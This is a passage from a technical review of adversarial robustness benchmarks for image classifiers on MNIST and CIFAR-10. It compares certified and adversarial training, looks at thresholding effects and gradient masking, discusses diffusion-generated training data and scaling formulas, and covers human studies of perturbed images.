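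The first network in each pair had ordinary adversarial training with PGD. The second learned to reproduce the first one's predictions, even on attacked images, while keeping its outputs within provable limits. To compute those limits, the trainer replaces each pixel with the range of values the attacker could give it, then calculates the range of every later value. The ranges widen layer by layer, and the training penalises the network when they become wide enough to allow a wrong answer. A separate program then tries to prove, for each image, that no allowed change alters the label.

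| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Adversarially trained: accuracy under AutoAttack | Trained for proof: accuracy under AutoAttack | Trained for proof: certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.97% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

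The true robust accuracy of each network trained for provable robustness lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack. On MNIST at radius 0.1, the two differ by 0.02 points, which leaves two of the 10,000 test images undecided. The gap on CIFAR-10 is 0.85 points at radius 8/255 and 3.31 points at 2/255, and on Tiny ImageNet it is 2.95 points. So on these networks, at most about 3% of test images were vulnerable but survived AutoAttack, and usually fewer. The size of the gap depends partly on the training. When Melis and colleagues gave less weight to the provable bounds in training on Tiny ImageNet, accuracy under AutoAttack rose, but beyond a certain point certified accuracy collapsed.

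On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the network trained for provable robustness was less accurate on unaltered images than its adversarially trained counterpart, at 53.69% compared with 73.55%. A specialised architecture in the same comparison reached a higher certified accuracy, 40.39%, with a clean accuracy of 54.84%.

Melis and colleagues estimated certified accuracy at roughly zero for the adversarially trained networks because they tried to verify the first ten images of each dataset, with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and proved none of them robust. Ten images are too few for a reliable estimate. Even if a quarter of all test images were provable, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time. The program may also have run out of time on images that are in fact robust. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack may be close to its true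 robust accuracy, but there is no useful lower bound to confirm it.

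## MNIST: high robust accuracy on nearly black-and-white digits

Adversarial training has had its best results on MNIST, despite the large attack radius. At ℓ∞ 0.3, the attacker can change every pixel by nearly a third of the range from black to white. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained a small network on clean digits. It correctly classified 99.2% of unaltered test images, but only 6.4% after a single FGSM step. They then trained the same architecture (two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters, then a layer of 1,024 units) against PGD, without extra data. That network's accuracy was 98.8% on clean images, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts.

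The extra steps alone lowered accuracy to 91.8%, and the restarts alone lowered it to 90.4%. Attacks built on other networks and transferred to this one were weaker, leaving accuracy between 95.4% and 97.0%. The strongest PGD setting left 95.7% when run on an independently trained copy, 6.4 points more than when the attacker had the network's own weights. The white-box figure is the one to quote, because a network's weights may not stay secret.

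Mądry and colleagues released the network and invited others to attack it. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) cites an attack from the following year that lowered the network's robust accuracy by only half a point, from 89.3% to 88.79%.

Later networks trained for certification have done somewhat better at the same radius. The best one in Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation had a certified accuracy of 93.32%. Melis and colleagues' 2026 network reached 93.98%, with 94.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, so it is provably robust on a larger share of test images than Mądry's network classified correctly under its weakest PGD test.

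### Why a threshold removes most of the attack

MNIST digits are nearly black and white. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), more than 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8.

At radius 0.3, an attacker can raise a background pixel of 0.05 to at most 0.35 and lower a pen-stroke pixel of 0.95 to at least 0.65. A classifier that first rounds each pixel to 0 or 1, with a threshold of 0.5, still gets 0 and 1 for these pixels, as it would without the attack. Only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the threshold, and these make up about 47 of the 784 pixels in an image.

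Rounding stops small changes from adding up, which is what makes them dangerous. Suppose a linear classifier gives every pixel a weight of magnitude 0.01. Without rounding, an attacker at radius 0.3 can shift its score by up to 784 × 0.01 × 0.3, or about 2.35. With rounding, the attacker can flip at most 47 pixels between 0 and 1, and changes to the other 737 are erased before the classifier sums them, so the score shifts by at most 0.47.

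*Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that an ordinary network with rounded inputs and no adversarial training was about as robust as Mądry's. Schott and colleagues tested rounding with a larger collection of attacks and found it less effective. At ℓ∞ 0.3, a network with rounded inputs kept 64% accuracy, compared with 0% for a plain network and 88% for Mądry's. Rounding therefore accounts for much of the robustness, though adversarial training still had a 24-point lead.

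Nobody built thresholds into Mądry's network, but training produced them anyway. When Mądry and colleagues inspected the first layer, they found that only three of its 32 filters mattered, and that each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter doesn't combine neighbouring pixels. It rescales each pixel x, subtracts a constant and replaces negative results with zero:

$$\max(0,\; \alpha x - \beta)$$

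Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give approximate values for one version of the network. Two of its filters switch on at a pixel value of 0.3 and the third at 0.7. One of the first two outputs 1.34 × (x − 0.3) wherever x is above 0.3. For the two example pixels, this filter outputs 0 and 0.87 before the attack, and 0.07 and 0.47 after it. The output for the stroke falls by nearly half but is still well above the output for the background. The attack can't raise a pixel that starts at exactly 0 above 0.3, so the filter's output for that pixel stays at 0.

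Mądry and colleagues tried to build the thresholds and some other learned features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but a simple PGD attack fooled the network on every test image. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had more success in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, where they replaced the first layer with two fixed filters, one switching on at ε and the other at 1 − ε. Under 20 steps of PGD at ℓ∞ radius 0.1, this change alone nearly matched the best robustness then known. The two results may differ because 0.1 is a much easier radius. The filters also pass on part of any change that crosses their threshold, whereas rounding removes any change that doesn't cross 0.5.

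Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on progressively smaller random subsets of MNIST, with and without the fixed filters. Networks with the filters needed significantly fewer images to reach a given robust accuracy, even though the original architecture could have learned the same filters and fixing them only reduced what the network could represent. This suggests that, to become robust on MNIST, networks normally need part of the training data to learn that the pixels are nearly binary. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels are not nearly binary, the filters made no significant difference.

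### Other norms and other radii

A threshold at 0.3 stops an attacker who may change every pixel by up to 0.3, but it does little against one who may change a few pixels by more. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3, the largest change allowed at ℓ∞ radius 0.3, has an ℓ2 length of 0.3 × √784, or 8.4. An ℓ2 radius of 2 is less than a quarter of that, but it lets an attacker raise 25 background pixels to 0.4, which is past the threshold.

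Gradient masking led Mądry and colleagues to overestimate their network's resistance to ℓ2 attacks. Under PGD, the network kept quite good accuracy even at ℓ2 radius 4.5, where the altered digits could confuse a person. Schott and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label and no gradients, and found that the median image needed an ℓ2 change of just 1.4 to be misclassified. Tramèr and Boneh found the same problem in their own network, trained with the same recipe. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, attacked another of Mądry's networks using the fact that this kind of network is exactly linear within each of a vast number of small regions. They solved for the smallest successful change inside one region and then moved on to a nearby one.

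| ℓ∞-trained MNIST network tested by | ℓ2 radius | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under the other attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schott and colleagues | 1.5 | 88% | 37% (Boundary Attack) |
| Tramèr and Boneh | 2 | 78.1% | 14.0% (Boundary Attack) |
| Croce and colleagues | 2 | 53.6% (10,000 restarts) | 3.2% (region by region) |

Tramèr and Boneh used 1,000 test images, and Croce and colleagues used 500. The last digit of these figures therefore means little, but the gaps between them are far too large for this imprecision to matter.

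The thresholds that protect the network against ℓ∞ attacks also explain why PGD fails here. The strong filters output zero on a background pixel of 0 and still do if the pixel rises slightly, so the gradient gives PGD almost no information about which background pixels are worth changing. Past 0.3 the filters switch on and the loss jumps. An ℓ∞ attack at 0.3 rarely reaches this jump, so PGD works far better in the norm used in training.

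Testing with PGD alone can even rank two networks in the wrong order. Tramèr and Boneh trained a second network against ℓ2 attacks of radius 2. Under ℓ2 PGD it scored 74.7%, lower than the ℓ∞-trained network's 78.1%. Under all their ℓ2 attacks together, the ℓ2-trained network scored 71.8% and the ℓ∞-trained one 11.3%, barely above the 8.5% of a network with no defence. The ℓ2-trained network scored 0.4% under ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.3, so the protection didn't transfer in either direction.

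Adversarial training can look harmful when robustness is measured in a different norm. Schott and colleagues counted how many pixels an attacker has to alter if each may take any value. Their attack adds black and white dots to an image until the network misclassifies it, then restores pixels one by one as long as the image stays misclassified. The median was nine pixels for an ordinary network and four for Mądry's adversarially trained one. With 12 pixels allowed, the ordinary network's accuracy was 19% and Mądry's was 0%.

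One remedy is to train against several norms at once, but this works poorly on MNIST. Tramèr and Boneh limited perturbations to 0.3 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2, and 10 in ℓ1 (the sum of the sizes of all the changes). Networks trained against only one of these norms reached 91.1%, 71.8% and 78.5% accuracy, respectively, under attacks in that norm. The best jointly trained network classified only 52.4% of images correctly when the attacker could pick whichever norm worked. It too had learned thresholds, which again kept the gradient attacks used in training from finding its ℓ1 and ℓ2 weaknesses. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also reports that MNIST networks trained against several norms are reasonably robust to gradient attacks but vulnerable to attacks that don't use gradients.

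The ℓ∞-trained network is also vulnerable to rotations and shifts of the digit. Its accuracy was 0.2% when the attacker could choose between an ℓ∞ change of 0.3 and moving the digit by up to 30 degrees and three pixels. Training against both kinds of change raised this to 83.8%, but that network's accuracy fell to 62.6% when the attacker combined a smaller rotation or shift with a smaller ℓ∞ change.

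Even within ℓ∞, the choice of 0.3 affects results more than it should. Schott and colleagues built a classifier that learns a separate model of what each digit looks like, rounds the input at 0.5, and picks the digit whose model best explains the image. At 0.3 it had 77% accuracy, against 88% for Mądry's network. At 0.35 it would have easily beaten Mądry's network, whose accuracy collapses soon after the radius it was trained for. The median change needed to fool Schott's classifier was 0.44, compared with 0.34 for Mądry's. Schott and colleagues concede that their design makes gradients hard to compute, which may have given it an unfair advantage. Still, the ranking reverses between 0.3 and 0.35, so it reflects how well each method fits the benchmark.

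### When the digit itself changes

At these radii, an altered 3 is often no longer a 3, although everything so far has assumed that it is. A network that still labels such an image a 3 is wrong.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) give an extreme case in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Two images that people read as a 1 and a 4 can become identical once a classifier rounds their pixels at 0.5. This happens if the extra strokes of the 4 are a grey just below the threshold, which people can see but rounding removes.

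Jacobsen and colleagues looked for such alterations within a fixed radius. For each test digit, they searched the training set for the image of a different digit that came closest to it after a small shift or rotation. They then moved the test digit's pixels towards that image as far as the radius allowed. This procedure does not use the classifier under test. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the work to a radius of 0.4 and added 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with ordinary ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

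| ℓ∞ radius | How the researchers made the alteration | Share of digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Automatically | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Automatically | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

The labellers weren't simply careless. On 98 of 100 unaltered digits, every one of them gave the same answer.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested several classifiers on the automatically altered digits that people had relabelled. At radius 0.3, an undefended network matched the new label on 33% of the digits, while Mądry's PGD-trained network matched it on none. These percentages come from a few dozen images at most, so they are imprecise, but every robust model in the comparison did worse than the undefended one. Networks trained at larger radii also matched the new labels less often than those trained at smaller radii.

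A certificate does not prevent this. Tramèr and colleagues tested a published network proven to keep the original label on at least 87% of test images under any change up to ℓ∞ 0.4. On 100 automatically altered digits at that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, which is consistent with the proof. It agreed with the people on 63% of these digits (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of the hand-altered ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the network's label stays the same, even on images where the label should change.

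If a person can turn 26% of test digits into other digits within radius 0.3, a classifier that always agrees with people would change its answer on all of them. The standard measure counts each change as a failure, so this classifier's robust accuracy could not exceed about 74%. The 26% estimate comes from only 50 digits and could easily be off by ten points, and someone more skilled at altering digits would push the 74% limit lower. But the best networks from the start of this section have certified accuracies near 94%, so for a good share of the test digits, they must be labelling altered versions in ways that people would reject.

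Ordinary test accuracy does not expose this because the MNIST test digits are centred, upright and clean, and the in-between shapes hardly occur among them. A network can therefore rely on cues that work on this dataset but don't define the digit. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which is a poor sign of an 8 in general but is fairly predictive in MNIST and survives changes of up to 0.4. When they added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than a network with no defence.

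### What a new method's MNIST score can show

Jacobsen and colleagues say MNIST is typically a poor choice for studying defences, because its pixels are almost binary and its classes are well separated. They used it anyway because these same properties mean that if defences based on pixel norms work on any vision task, they should work on MNIST.

That makes failure on MNIST informative. Testing a defence there takes little compute, and it has exposed several broken ones, including logit squeezing. Tramèr and Boneh make a similar argument for keeping the dataset. If nobody can train a network to resist attacks in three norms at once on handwritten digits, there is little reason to expect it on photographs. MNIST is also a good place to develop methods of proof, since the networks are small and the gap between certified and attacked accuracy is already below one percentage point. It remains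 useful for this even if an alteration changes a digit's correct label, because the aim is to test whether a method can prove a stated property, whether or not that property is desirable.

Success shows much less. Rounding the pixels gives 64% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 0.3, which is a sensible baseline for any claim at that radius, and a new method that scores 60% has not beaten it. A method that scores 90% may have learned the same thresholds, and inspecting its first layer or running a gradient-free ℓ2 attack would help to show whether it has. Neither result is much evidence about robustness on colour photographs. Schott and colleagues' digit-modelling classifier had 99% clean accuracy on MNIST, but a preliminary version for CIFAR-10 had only 54%.

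Small differences between high scores are the least useful. At radius 0.1, Melis and colleagues' networks already scored above 98.5%, which leaves almost no room for a better method to show an improvement. At 0.3 there is more room, but a network may gain a point, from 94% to 95%, by keeping the original label on digits that people now read differently. An intermediate radius might avoid both problems, but the human studies covered only 0.3 and 0.4, so they don't show how small it would have to be.

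## CIFAR-10: nearly a decade of gains, their sources and their likely ceiling

CIFAR-10 images lack the nearly binary pixels that make robustness easier to achieve on MNIST. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained a wide residual network on the 50,000 training images alone, and it classified 45.8% of the test images correctly under 20 steps of PGD at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. The network scores 44.04% under AutoAttack, and this is the figure to compare with later records, which are all AutoAttack scores at the same norm and radius.

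| Year | Network | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | WRN-70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | WRN-70-16 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| 2023 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | ViT-L/2 | 50 million | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| 2024, revised 2025 | WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse | 300 million | 93.6% | 75.28% |

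Clean accuracy rose by more than ten points between 2020 and 2025, and robust accuracy rose too. With the same network and training data, adjusting the loss weight in TRADES raises one and lowers the other, but larger networks and more images improved both.

### Where the gains came from

Between 2017 and 2020 the record rose by 13.1 points, through both larger networks and better training methods. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) lists two WRN-34-10 networks from 2020 that used no extra data and scored 53.51% and 56.17%, so the choice of method could make a difference of nearly three points at a fixed network size. Gowal and colleagues reached 57.14% with the much larger WRN-70-16.

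The next 9.0 points came with the same architecture. Gowal and colleagues added 100 million images from a generative model and trained for 2,000 epochs instead of 200. (An epoch here is always 50,000 images, real or generated.) The two changes depend on each other. Long adversarial training on 50,000 real images leads to robust overfitting, where robust accuracy falls on the test images while still rising on the training images. A large supply of fresh images prevents this, so longer training improves robust accuracy on the test images.

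In 2023 Wang and colleagues switched to a newer generator and gained another 4.6 points. They used the same architecture, batch size and number of epochs as Gowal and colleagues, and half as many generated images. Of all the steps in the series, this one comes closest to changing only one thing.

Bartoldson and colleagues raised the best robust accuracy by 3.0 points in 2024. They gained about 0.9 of those points with the same amount of compute as the 2023 record, by training a network less than a third the size of that record's (WRN-82-8) on more images, which reached 71.59%. The rest came from using more compute to train a larger network, WRN-94-16, on 500 million examples, most of them drawn from a pool of 300 million generated images.

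The 2025 network is a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into small patches and combines information from all of them at every layer. A WideResNet combines only neighbouring pixels at each layer. At the AAAI conference in 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reported 74.97% for the larger of two transformers, although one of their tables has 74.94%. They used Wang and colleagues' 50 million images throughout, so their results separate the effects of architecture, size and training time:

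| Network | Parameters | Epochs | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 (Wang and colleagues) | 267 million | 2,000 | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 74.97% |

Of the 4.3 points between the first row and the last, switching to a small transformer accounts for 0.6, enlarging it for 0.9 and training longer for 2.8. The paper's title emphasises the architecture more than these numbers justify. Still, Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-94-16 trained for just as long, on more and better images, and finished 1.3 points lower, so the transformer seems to use long training better. The new optimiser (the rule for updating weights) that Wu and colleagues adopted doesn't explain the difference, because it raised the score of a WRN-28-10 only from 67.31%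 to 67.42%.

All these records are for one threat model. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares published ℓ∞-trained networks under AutoAttack at ℓ2 radius 0.5, a kind of attack they were not trained against. Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10 scores 67.31% in the usual ℓ∞ test and 70.25% in the ℓ2 test. Their WRN-70-16 scores 70.69% and 69.78%, and Peng and colleagues' modified version of it scores 71.07% and 68.71%. From the first network to the third, the ℓ∞ score rises by 3.8 points and the ℓ2 score falls by 1.5. A WRN-70-16 trained against ℓ2 attacks scores 84.86% in the ℓ2 test.

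### How generated images enter training

The generators behind these results are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To make a new image, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a picture is left. Wang and colleagues used one called EDM, trained only on CIFAR-10 images. They generated images class by class, so each image came with a label. Earlier work used a generator that could not generate images of a chosen class, and had to label its output afterwards.

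For their smallest set, Wang and colleagues generated five million images, scored each with an ordinary classifier, and kept the best-scoring fifth of every class, or one million images in total. They kept every generated image for larger sets. Each training batch contained 30% real images with the one-million set and 20% with larger sets, and the rest were generated. An epoch with the one-million set contained 15,000 real images and 35,000 generated ones, and took no longer than an epoch without generated images. They applied the attack and the TRADES loss in the same way to both kinds of image. The same method also raised robust accuracy on SVHN and Tiny ImageNet.

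Wu and colleagues varied the proportion for ViT-B/2, with 1,000 epochs of training and a 40-step PGD test at ℓ∞ radius 8/255:

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 80% | 94.17% | 73.52% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

A network trained only on generated images did almost as well as the best mixture of real and generated images, and beat the network trained only on real photographs by 16.7 points. This is surprising because the generator itself was trained only on those same 50,000 photographs. The likely explanation is that over 1,000 epochs, the network trained on real images is shown each one 1,000 times and can memorise it, while the network trained on 50 million generated images is shown each about once and has to learn patterns that carry over to new images. Generated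 images have also worked better than extra real ones. Before 2023, the best WRN-70-16 trained with real images from outside CIFAR-10 scored 66.58%, four points less than Wang and colleagues' network.

### Whether image quality is what matters

Researchers usually measure the quality of generated images by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images as represented by an image-recognition network. A lower FID means a closer match. The older generator behind the 2021 record has an FID of 3.17 and EDM has one of 1.97, when neither is given a class to generate. According to Wang and colleagues, people cannot tell the two generators' images apart, yet EDM's images led to better classifiers.

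The gain also holds for small sets of generated images. With one million generated images and 400 epochs of training, a WRN-28-10 reached 61.51% robust accuracy using the older generator and 63.35% using EDM, while clean accuracy rose from 88.10% to 91.12%. The two groups used somewhat different training losses, so the images may not account for the whole gain.

Huang and colleagues doubt that image quality is the main reason generated data helps. They measured how many independent directions in a WRN-28-10's internal features were needed to keep 99% of its clean accuracy, and found 14 when the network was trained on real images and 11 when it was trained with generated ones. They suggest a link with earlier evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. If so, generated images may help partly because they are typical examples of their classes, which a lower FID would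 not capture. The evidence is thin, just one small change in one measure, and they offer the idea only as a direction for later work.

Their own method also uses the diffusion model during adversarial training, adding a penalty when the classifier's internal features for an attacked image differ from the diffusion model's features for the original image. At ℓ∞ radius 8/255, this raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a WRN-34-10 trained without generated images from 55.27% to 57.71%. With 20 million generated images, a WRN-28-10 improved only from 67.31% to 67.86%, which suggests that the penalty and the images provide partly the same benefit. The best network in the study, a ViT-B/2 trained with 50 million generated images, improved from 71.31% to 72.03%.

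### MeanSparse and the top of the leaderboard

The highest published score came from modifying a trained network without retraining it. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added an operation at the activation functions of Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-94-16. The operation replaces a feature's value with the feature's average when the two are close. Amini and colleagues argue that small variations around the average contribute little to recognising an image but carry much of an attack's effect. Robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 75.28%, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

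This kind of method warrants suspicion because wherever the operation flattens a feature, small changes to the input have no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that their method masks gradients. They tested it with an adaptive attack and a black-box attack, but only on a ResNet-18, and no outside group appears to have published an adaptive attack on the record network. AutoAttack's gradient-free component offers limited protection against a false result. Another gradient-free attack proved similarly limited on the squeezed MNIST networks.

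Two easy tests would settle much of the doubt. An attacker could skip the MeanSparse operation when computing gradients but keep it in the network being attacked. An attacker could also build adversarial examples on the original WRN-94-16 and try them on the modified network, since the two share all their weights. Without such tests, 74.97% is the safer figure for the record. The MeanSparse network leads the ViT-L/2 by 31 test images.

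According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the MeanSparse network was still first on RobustBench in July 2026. But the newest network listed dated from 2024, so the leaderboard's top score is no longer good evidence of what current methods can do. Huang and colleagues' 2026 result of 72.03% is well below the record, but they trained a small transformer for 2,000 epochs and did not combine their method with a larger network or longer training.

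### A formula for robust accuracy

With more compute, networks might simply continue to improve. To find out how far, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images. They used seven image sources with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65, and let each network see nearly every image only once. They then fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images. With N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training images and F for the FID, it comes to

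$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the number of images grows. The third depends only on image quality, so no amount of network size or data removes it. A straight line fitted to the trained networks converts the loss to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is about a point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack:

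$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

For WRN-94-16, with 366 million parameters, 500 million training examples and an FID of about 1.65, the three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561. They add up to 0.695, which converts to an accuracy of 73.7%. The network's AutoAttack score of 73.71% implies about 74.7% under PGD, so the formula is off by roughly a point. Most of the predicted loss comes from the third term. The formula predicts that an infinitely large network would gain only 4.4 points, and that an infinite supply of images of the same quality would add only 5.6.

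With both N and D infinite, only the third term is left, and the ceiling depends on the FID alone:

| FID of the generated images | Predicted ceiling under PGD |
|---|---|
| 14.26 | 70% |
| 3.17 (the older generator) | 81% |
| 1.65 (the best in the study) | 84% |
| 0 (perfect images) | 90% |

The formula is also relevant to the dispute about image quality. For a WRN-70-16 and 100 million training examples, lowering FID from 3.17 to 1.82, the value for class-conditional EDM, should add about 1.9 points. Wang and colleagues gained 4.6 points, so something other than FID, perhaps more reliable labels or another difference in the training recipe, may account for the rest.

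Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, even with perfect images, a network would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations of training to match human performance, which they put near 90%. That is about 700 million times the compute used for WRN-94-16, and would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years. They conclude that progress has to come from better algorithms and architectures, because scaling alone would require an impractical amount of compute.

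That conclusion is more reliable than the compute estimate. Near the formula's ceiling, accuracy rises so slowly with compute that a tiny change in the target changes the required compute enormously. With the published constants, which are rounded, 10³⁰ operations give about 88.7% accuracy, and a hundredth of that compute gives 88.0%. The best use of 10³⁰ operations would be to train a network of nearly 3 trillion parameters on about 46 trillion images. The largest network used in the fit had 316 million parameters, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of nearly 10,000 in network size, and by more than 100,000 in data.

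The 90% plateau is also uncertain. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a second formula that treats image quality more flexibly. Its constant for perfect images is 0.52 instead of 0.48, which the same straight line converts to a ceiling of 87%. Both ceilings assume WideResNets and images with an FID of zero, which nobody has produced. The first formula predicts about 72% under AutoAttack for a WideResNet with as many parameters and training examples as Wu and colleagues' ViT-L/2. The transformer scored almost three points higher, so a new architecture can shift the curve and perhaps the ceiling.

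### What people see in the images that fool the network

A plateau below 100% might be an artefact of the formula, or it might mean that an attack at this radius can leave an image with no correct answer. Bartoldson and colleagues investigated the second possibility using the 2,629 test images that WRN-94-16 got wrong under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions and rated their confidence in each answer as high or low. The three people then labelled the clean versions.

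On average, the people gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated overall human accuracy at 90.46% by assuming that people would also be right on all 7,371 images the network had classified correctly. GPT-4 recognised 44% of the attacked images, which gives an overall accuracy of 85.31% on the same assumption.

They also counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. This left 1,902 valid images and 727 invalid ones. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the raters made the same mistake as the network, for example by seeing a dog in what had been a horse. The others showed nothing recognisable. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 7,371 out of 9,273, or 79.49%, and the estimated human accuracy is 96.46%.

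The basic finding is believable because every rater did at least 21% worse on the attacked images than on the clean ones, and the MNIST studies had already shown that alterations within a permitted radius can change what people see. The exact figures are less reliable because all three raters belonged to the research team. They knew the dataset, so they may have been better than other people at guessing what a blurred shape had been, and a different group could have drawn the line between valid and invalid elsewhere.

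The comparison between people and the network is also unequal, because people looked at images that AutoAttack had altered to fool this particular network, and no one searched for changes that would fool people. Bartoldson and colleagues note that their figures do not show how well people would do against an attack designed to fool them. If such an attack would find even a few more images that confuse people, then human robust accuracy, defined as it is for the network, must be lower than 90.46%.

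The assumption about the other 7,371 images also favours people. If they mislabelled just 1% of them, the estimate would fall to 89.7%, and at 5% it would fall to 86.8%. Some errors are likely, because the raters also mislabelled clean images. Their accuracy was 25% lower on attacked images than on the clean versions, which implies that they got between 11% and 15% of the clean ones wrong, depending on whether the 25% is a difference or a ratio. So at least three in ten of their errors on attacked images may have had nothing to do with the attack. The clean versions were harder than average, though, since the network's clean accuracy of 93.68% means that it got about 630 of the 2,629 wrong before any attack.

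The corrected score of 79.49% is biased upward because Bartoldson and colleagues looked for invalid images only among the network's failures. Some of its 7,371 successes may also be invalid, if AutoAttack changed the image beyond recognition and the network kept a label that no longer fits. If 500 were invalid, excluding them would lower the score to 78.3%. An attack also alters images differently for each network, so the list of 727 invalid images can't be used to correct other networks' scores.

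Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the human estimate of 90.46% is close to the formula's 90% ceiling. This agreement is weak support for either number, because the human figure is an optimistic estimate for people facing attacks on a single network, and the ceiling is a long extrapolation that drops to 87% under an equally reasonable formula. The share of invalid images may also change as networks improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues, who found that attacks on robust networks confuse people more than attacks on ordinary ones do.

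A network with the same robust accuracy as people would not necessarily classify images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this on ImageNet, a much larger dataset of photographs. Using four classifiers trained at ℓ∞ radius 4/255, they generated 1,008 images on which two of the four confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

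The four classifiers agreed with people about half the time. This was bound to happen, because when two classifiers give opposite answers to a two-way question, exactly one of them matches any given person. The results for 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the images, are more informative. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Nobody has run this test on the CIFAR-10 record holders.

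### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without saying what an ordinary network would achieve. Bunzel calculated the difference for every network on the RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026, including 98 for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. Their average clean accuracy is 87.49%. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.50%, so the average gap is 12.0 points. (Some of the paper's figure captions contradict its tables, and the numbers here come from the tables.)

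The 12.0-point gap overstates how much clean accuracy is lost to adversarial training, because the best ordinary classifiers have different architectures and some of those compared were trained on enormous outside collections of images. Bunzel also compared 96 of the robust networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, and the average gap shrank to 7.6 points. Only 41 of the 96 matches are exact. The gap for those is 7.9 points, so the approximate matches don't seem to distort the average much, though they can mislead in individual cases. For example, nobody has published the clean accuracy of an ordinary WRN-70-16, so Bunzel substituted the 95.34% of a WRN-40-8, which is much shallower and half as wide.

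Both averages include many old networks. The ten most robust average 93.65% clean accuracy, which is 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier. The MeanSparse network has the same gap. It mislabels 6.4% of unaltered images, about 13 times the best ordinary classifier's 0.5%.

Matching architectures exactly still doesn't control for training data. The recent robust networks learned from tens or hundreds of millions of generated images, while the ordinary networks in the comparison mostly learned from 50,000 real ones. Wu and colleagues' ViT-L/2 has a clean accuracy of 95.76%, higher than the ordinary WRN-40-8, but this doesn't mean that adversarial training left its clean accuracy intact, because an ordinary ViT-L/2 trained on the same generated images for just as long might well do better still. Bunzel proposes training ordinary versions of the missing architectures under a common protocol.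 If these were also trained on the generated images, the remaining gap in clean accuracy would be a fair measure of how much adversarial training lowers it on CIFAR-10.

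## SVHN: easy to classify, hard to make robust

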